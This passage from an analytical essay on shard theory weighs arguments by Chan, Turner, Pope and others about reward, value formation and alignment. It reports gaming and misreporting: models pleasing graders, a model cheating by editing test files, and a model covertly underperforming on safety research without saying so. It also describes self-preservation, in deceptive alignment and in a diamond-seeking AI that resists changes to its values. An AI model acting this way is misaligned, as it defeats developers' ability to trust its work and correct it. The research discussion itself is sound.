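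These results support the part of Chan's argument that Turner disputed using the example of wolves, because this model relied more on a representation of what earns reward after more reinforcement learning. But they come from one training run, and Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish wanting approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else. The promise test also does not show a preference for getting reward without doing the task, because the model that broke its promise also finished the task.

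Some of their other tests come closer to that. In one, a user asks for an odd number while a note shows that the grader rewards even ones, and a late copy of o3 gave an even one. In tests like this, the early and late copies aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42% of cases. That is well short of Turner's 70%, and giving an even number is not tampering. But his 2022 definition of a reward optimizer did not require tampering, only that the agent reliably prefer reward without the task, so his later prediction is harder to refute than his original claim.

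The two kinds of reward hacking may also be less separate than Turner suggests. Højmark and colleagues tested a model that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short programming problems, the grader's supposed preference about code style had an average effect of 86 percentage points on this model, compared with 33 on the original model. The invented documents never mentioned the cheating it had learned, so specification gaming seems to have made it more inclined to please graders in general. A second model showed a smaller rise, from 2 to 15 points.

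Chan predicted behavior *like* reward hacking, which includes specification gaming, so he was right about what models would do. His explanation, that models would come to pursue a representation of reward directly, now also has some support. Turner is still right that nobody has shown that ordinary training produces an agent that mainly wants the reward signal itself.

### Whether to keep inner and outer alignment apart

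Thesis 8 depends on an agent departing from a flawed reward function in ways that cancel out the flaws. Turner makes the case at length in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, which argues against trying to solve outer and inner alignment separately. He argues that an AI that cared only about the objective its makers gave it would care about getting high evaluations rather than about what the evaluator was trying to measure, so it would fool the evaluator if that raised its score. The objective would therefore have to withstand every trick a very capable AI could think of, which Turner suspects is harder than solving alignment as a whole.

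He would rather use reward as a tool, which need not resemble the result, just as a chisel need not look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it treats for lifting its front paws. This is a good example of a reward that helps produce the desired behavior without expressing the final goal. It is a weaker example of errors canceling out, since the trainer can later reward standing instead.

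Turner's main example of errors that do cancel out is people. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is not maximizing the output of his brain's reward circuitry, so Turner counts the soldier's loyalty to his friends as a welcome inner alignment failure. Pope concluded that human values have only ever come from such failures, so the way to give them to an AI might be "a carefully orchestrated inner alignment failure". Both arguments depend on shard theory being right about people.

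Chan liked the idea of solving the two problems together and agreed that the line between them is not very clean. He wanted to keep the distinction because it helps researchers divide the work. Some can improve methods for judging an AI's behavior, such as having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge, and focus on how well those methods work on average. Others can study how to prevent inner misalignment without first having to specify human values. Chan also doubted that the objective has to be perfect. He thought it might be enough to have an overseer that is smarter than the AI and improves along with it. Turner had already rejected that idea because the overseer would still have to judge correctly every plan the AI could come up with. Turner accepted that one can just reward wins in chess, where the rules define winning exactly.

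The newer evidence favors Chan here. Flaws in the reward cancel out only if the agent departs from the reward in the right direction, but a model that follows its grader reproduces the grader's mistakes in its behavior. Inner alignment in the traditional sense is not much of a problem for such a model, as one of Turner's commenters observed, and the quality of the reward function becomes more important. More varied training might have fixed the CoinRun agent, but it may not help here because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model pursuing the grader's approval and one pursuing the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

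One technique works somewhat as Thesis 8 suggests. In inoculation prompting, developers keep a reward that a model can get by cheating, but tell the model during training that the cheating is allowed. They aim to stop it from learning to defy them more broadly. According to Højmark and colleagues, this partly reduces the harm, but models can still generalize badly afterwards.

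## Theses 6, 7 and 9: how values form and whether training can shape them

Flaws in a reward function can cancel out only if developers can predict and control the values that training produces. Theses 6 and 7 are about whether they can. Thesis 9 is also relevant, because people are shard theorists' main example of rewards producing good values.

### Path dependence

Chan's simplest example of path dependence is a Q-learner, a program that estimates how much reward each action will lead to. Suppose its estimates start far too low, it always takes the action with the highest estimate, and nothing in its world happens by chance. The first route that earns any reward will then be rated above everything the program has not tried, so it will follow that route forever. With a different first step, it would have settled permanently on a different route.

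His other example is a study by McCoy and colleagues of BERT, an early language model. They trained 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of one small part. On ordinary test sentences, all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on items that swapped subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor."

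Chan considered some path dependence uncontroversial, but shard theorists expect a lot of it from almost all current reinforcement learning methods. Chan thought developers could fix many cases caused by too little exploration, for instance by first training an agent to predict large amounts of data, or by having it imitate people. Based on his selection argument, he also expected training and testing to remove odd values that do not match the reward perfectly. He made an exception for deceptive alignment, in which an agent behaves well during training to protect its own goals, so he thought it more productive to study path dependence as part of preventing deception.

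The BERT copies are a problem for this view, because testing removes an odd disposition only if some test reveals it. The ordinary test could not distinguish the copies that handled swapped sentences well from those that always failed on them, even though none of the copies was deceptive.

Pope and Turner made a narrower claim than Thesis 6. They thought the human learning process and environment produce many of the same biases in nearly everyone, so those biases can't depend much on one person's history.

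### Whether the design of the network matters

The other half of Thesis 6 is architecture independence, the claim that different network designs end up with similar values if they are given the same training. Chan's example compares a large transformer, the design behind current language models, with a large convolutional network, a design used mostly for images. He wrote that shard theorists "sometimes" make this claim and called it very controversial. Many researchers think networks need particular built-in structures to develop humanlike values.

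Chan said he was quite confused about this. Different designs often have similar abilities at similar sizes, which fits the claim, but his experience with small networks suggested otherwise. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, had trained some small ones on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. These networks represent numbers as waves at certain key frequencies and add them by combining the waves. Chan reported that a one-layer transformer used 3–5 key frequencies, while a two-layer MLP, a simpler kind of network, used up to 50 with about as many parameters.

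Networks of the same design also varied in their key frequencies. Chan showed four one-layer transformers trained on the same data with the same settings. Three had 4 key frequencies and one had 3, compared with 5 in Nanda's original. The frequencies themselves also differed.

This is weak evidence about values. The networks solve the same task by different internal means, and they have no values to compare. Chan argued that different mechanisms lead to different behavior on new inputs, but any two of these networks that add every pair of numbers correctly give the same answer on every input.

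Chan returned to the question with Bilal Chughtai and Nanda in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which covers a broader class of similar problems. They found that small networks all used solutions from one family, but that which solutions a network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. If values form in a similar way, people might be able to predict what kind of values training will produce but not the exact ones.

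Turner has cited evidence for architecture independence. In image classification experiments, networks of different designs learned the same examples first, and the stronger networks then learned harder ones. But this evidence is about the order in which networks acquire abilities, and the researchers also constructed artificial datasets in which the pattern disappeared.

*Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (ErisApprentice, 2024) pointed out that a dog given the same experiences as a person would probably end up with quite different values. A commenter answered that a dog's brain also rewards different tastes and smells, and limits what the dog can learn. A child with a dog's brain might never learn to read, and so would never value reading. The commenter took architecture independence to apply only when rewards and abilities are the same. This reading answers the dog example but makes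 the claim much less useful, because engineers usually adopt a new architecture for its different abilities.

### Turner's plan for an AI that wants diamonds

Thesis 7 requires developers to reliably predict a model's final values from a description of its training. They could then work backwards from the values they want to which rewards to give and when. Path dependence makes this harder because the prediction must account for every detail that affects the result, including some that have nothing to do with rewards. Chan's four transformers were trained on the whole dataset at every step, so the order of the data cannot explain their differences, which apparently came from their random initial weights.

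Chan agreed that a suitable procedure exists in principle but expected it to be quite difficult in practice. He considered this mainly an empirical question and wanted more concrete proposals and experiments.

Turner had published one concrete proposal in October 2022, describing how fairly ordinary methods might produce an AI that wants to make diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values, and the proposal counts as a success if the AI makes lots of diamonds, even if it also kills everyone.

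Developers first train a large model to predict data and imitate people, including people fetching diamonds, so that it has a concept of diamonds before it gets any rewards. Then they reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects. Turner expects this to strengthen something like "if there is a diamond, go to it", because few other concepts in the network would separate the rewarded cases from the penalized ones so simply. Harder tasks follow, from simulated chess to real mazes, always with a diamond at the end. By the time the AI understands its own training, it wants diamonds and can foresee that some changes to its values would lead to fewer of them, so it acts to prevent those changes.

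Nate Soares raised four objections:

- **Intelligence.** Training that is only about diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot. Tasks that require thinking would also reward other goals, such as understanding the world.
- **Lookalikes.** The AI might come to want glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds.
- **Reflection.** Once the AI thinks about its conflicting impulses, it might resolve them in unexpected ways. A person may love mocking opponents and feel only faint unease about it, yet side with the unease on reflection.
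- **The wrong problem.** The original challenge was to build an AI that definitely optimizes for one simple thing. Soares thought Turner's plan would teach researchers little about how to do that.

Turner replied that his plan already included tasks that require thinking, and that he expected the AI to develop other shards as well. He agreed that the diamond-shard might not form properly and called this a primary way the plan could fail, though he thought fairly simple measures would plausibly prevent it. He argued that an AI that mainly wanted diamonds would, on reflection, reject any resolution it expected to produce no diamonds. He had not tried to build a pure diamond maximizer, which he considered a badly chosen problem.

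The answer about reflection works only if the AI already has a strong diamond-shard that is about diamonds, so the plan depends heavily on early training. Such training can go wrong, as in Turner's later maze project, where the mouse learned to head for the corner as well as the cheese. Turner's plan includes sapphires and chairs to prevent this kind of mistake, but they rule out only the lookalikes that developers think of.

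In *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* (2022), Thomas Kwa worked with Udell to look for weaknesses in a related plan to make an AI corrigible, meaning willing to let people modify it. Kwa thought developers would still have to predict which shards a reward schedule creates, describe the behavior they want, and make values develop predictably as the AI becomes superintelligent. Rewarding behavior cannot separate two motives that lead to the same actions throughout training, so developers would also need to see inside the network or supervise how it reaches its answers.

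Kwa was especially doubtful about the last stage, because human values do not seem to come only from bargaining between shards. Kwa's concern for animals came partly from the high status of such concern in the surrounding culture and partly from noticing that animal suffering resembles human suffering. It also came from a month as a vegan, after which Kwa decided that not associating animals with food led to better moral intuitions. A commenter, apparently Turner, replied that shard theory works with the natural tendencies of learning systems, while trying to solve outer and inner alignment separately works against them. Kwa then claimed only that shard theory's version of the problem was not clearly much easier. *Shard theory alignment requires magic* makes a similar complaint about reward-shaping plans like Turner's, where "magic" means steps that nobody yet knows how to carry out.

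On AXRP, Filan asked Pope why researchers should not look for a way to align an AI with whatever goal someone has. Pope was inclined to think that no such method exists, which fits poorly with a strong reading of Thesis 7. His plan to copy the process behind human values does not need such a method, because it has to produce only one kind of result.

### How predictable training has been

Experiments on more recent language models provide some of the evidence Chan asked for. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Training on similar code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for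 a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

The experiment trained the model on examples rather than rewards, so it tests Thesis 7 only indirectly. The difference between the two versions is encouraging for shard theorists because it shows that a small change in context can determine which disposition a model learns. But Betley and colleagues could not fully explain why narrow training had such broad effects.

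*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a disposition that grew during reinforcement learning itself. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as research on AI capabilities, but only about 10% in matched tasks framed as safety research. It did not tell anyone it was doing worse work. OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts but did not find the exact cause. Explaining a disposition after training should be easier than predicting it beforehand, so the failure to find the cause is a bad sign for Thesis 7.

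Chan's doubts about Thesis 7 look justified so far. Training strongly affects what models tend to do, but developers often discover those effects only afterwards. They can still produce many traits on purpose, such as a polite tone, and can sometimes use inoculation prompting to reduce a side effect they foresee.

### Whether people work this way

Kwa thought the main hope of shard theory was the analogy with humans, whose reward circuitry produces human values fairly reliably without spelling them out. Pope and Turner's account of how this happens makes three assumptions about the brain:

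1. Most of its circuits, particularly in the cortex, start out more or less random at the local level, and learning gives them their content.
2. The brain does self-supervised learning, which means that it learns by constantly predicting what it will sense next.
3. The brain does reinforcement learning, as in the example of the baby and the juice.

Chan declined to judge the neuroscience and asked to hear from experts.

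The first assumption has caused the most argument. Turner supported it by pointing out that the concept of death will not form in the same neurons in every brain, so the genome cannot wire a fear directly to it and people must come to fear death indirectly. Pope told Filan on AXRP that the genome specifies how the cortex is structured at birth and hard-codes some behavior elsewhere. He compared the newborn cortex to a neural network before training, whose starting structure contains little information about behavior.

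The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller called this a relatively "blank slate" theory in *The heritability of human values* (2022) and argued that genetics research contradicts it. He relied on heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. A 2015 analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 49%. Growing up in the same family typically made a negligible difference. Political values are about 40% heritable. Miller also thought shard theory implied that genes should matter less as people grow up and learn, but the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

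Turner had already answered a similar objection from another reader by arguing that mathematical ability is heritable too, but evolution is unlikely to have hard-coded it, since early humans had little use for it. Genes could instead affect how quickly certain brain regions learn or how their neurons first connect. Pope told Miller that he would have guessed a heritability of about 50% for values, and that shard theory is about how genes influence values, not how much. Genes can also make people's reward circuitry differ. Pope thought it would have been impossible to domesticate foxes if they all had the same reward circuitry.

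Differences in reward circuitry could also explain why heritability rises with age. Pope pointed out that an untrained AI agent acts at random and reflects its reward function more as training goes on. Byrnes gave a human example in the discussion of Miller's essay. A woman might have genes that make authoritarian ideas appealing, but she cannot become an authoritarian until she comes across those ideas, which may not happen until she is an adult.

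These replies are convincing about the heritability figures. But Pope said that shard theory probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism, so ordinary heritability figures cannot support the theory either.

Miller also made an argument that does not depend on the figures. Lungs need oxygen and nitrogen to grow properly, but it would be odd to say they learn their structure from the air. In the same way, a brain might need certain experiences to develop an evolved fear or preference without learning it in the sense Pope and Turner mean. This is a more serious challenge to the first assumption, and neither side offered evidence that would settle it. Turner told Miller that the theory's account of how values form did not depend on the assumption, but that he would trust the account less if the assumption were false.

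ErisApprentice, a student on an AI safety course, wrote the 2024 essay in response to Chan's request for experts, and concludes that shard theory describes conditioning fairly well. In one study cited in the essay, colored circles that had once earned people money kept catching their attention, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine. But people also direct their attention according to their goals, and ErisApprentice found no account of this in shard theory. ErisApprentice adds that people probably get most of the ideas behind their long-term plans from watching and listening to others, not from their own rewards. Pope might answer that thoughts can activate shards too, as he did when Filan brought up vegans and menus. The point about learning from others is harder to answer, because it suggests that a person's history of rewards explains only part of what they value.

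Even if Thesis 9 is false, shard theory could still be right about AI systems, many of which fit the three assumptions better than the brain does. But Thesis 7 would have less support, because human upbringing is its best example of rewards reliably producing good values.
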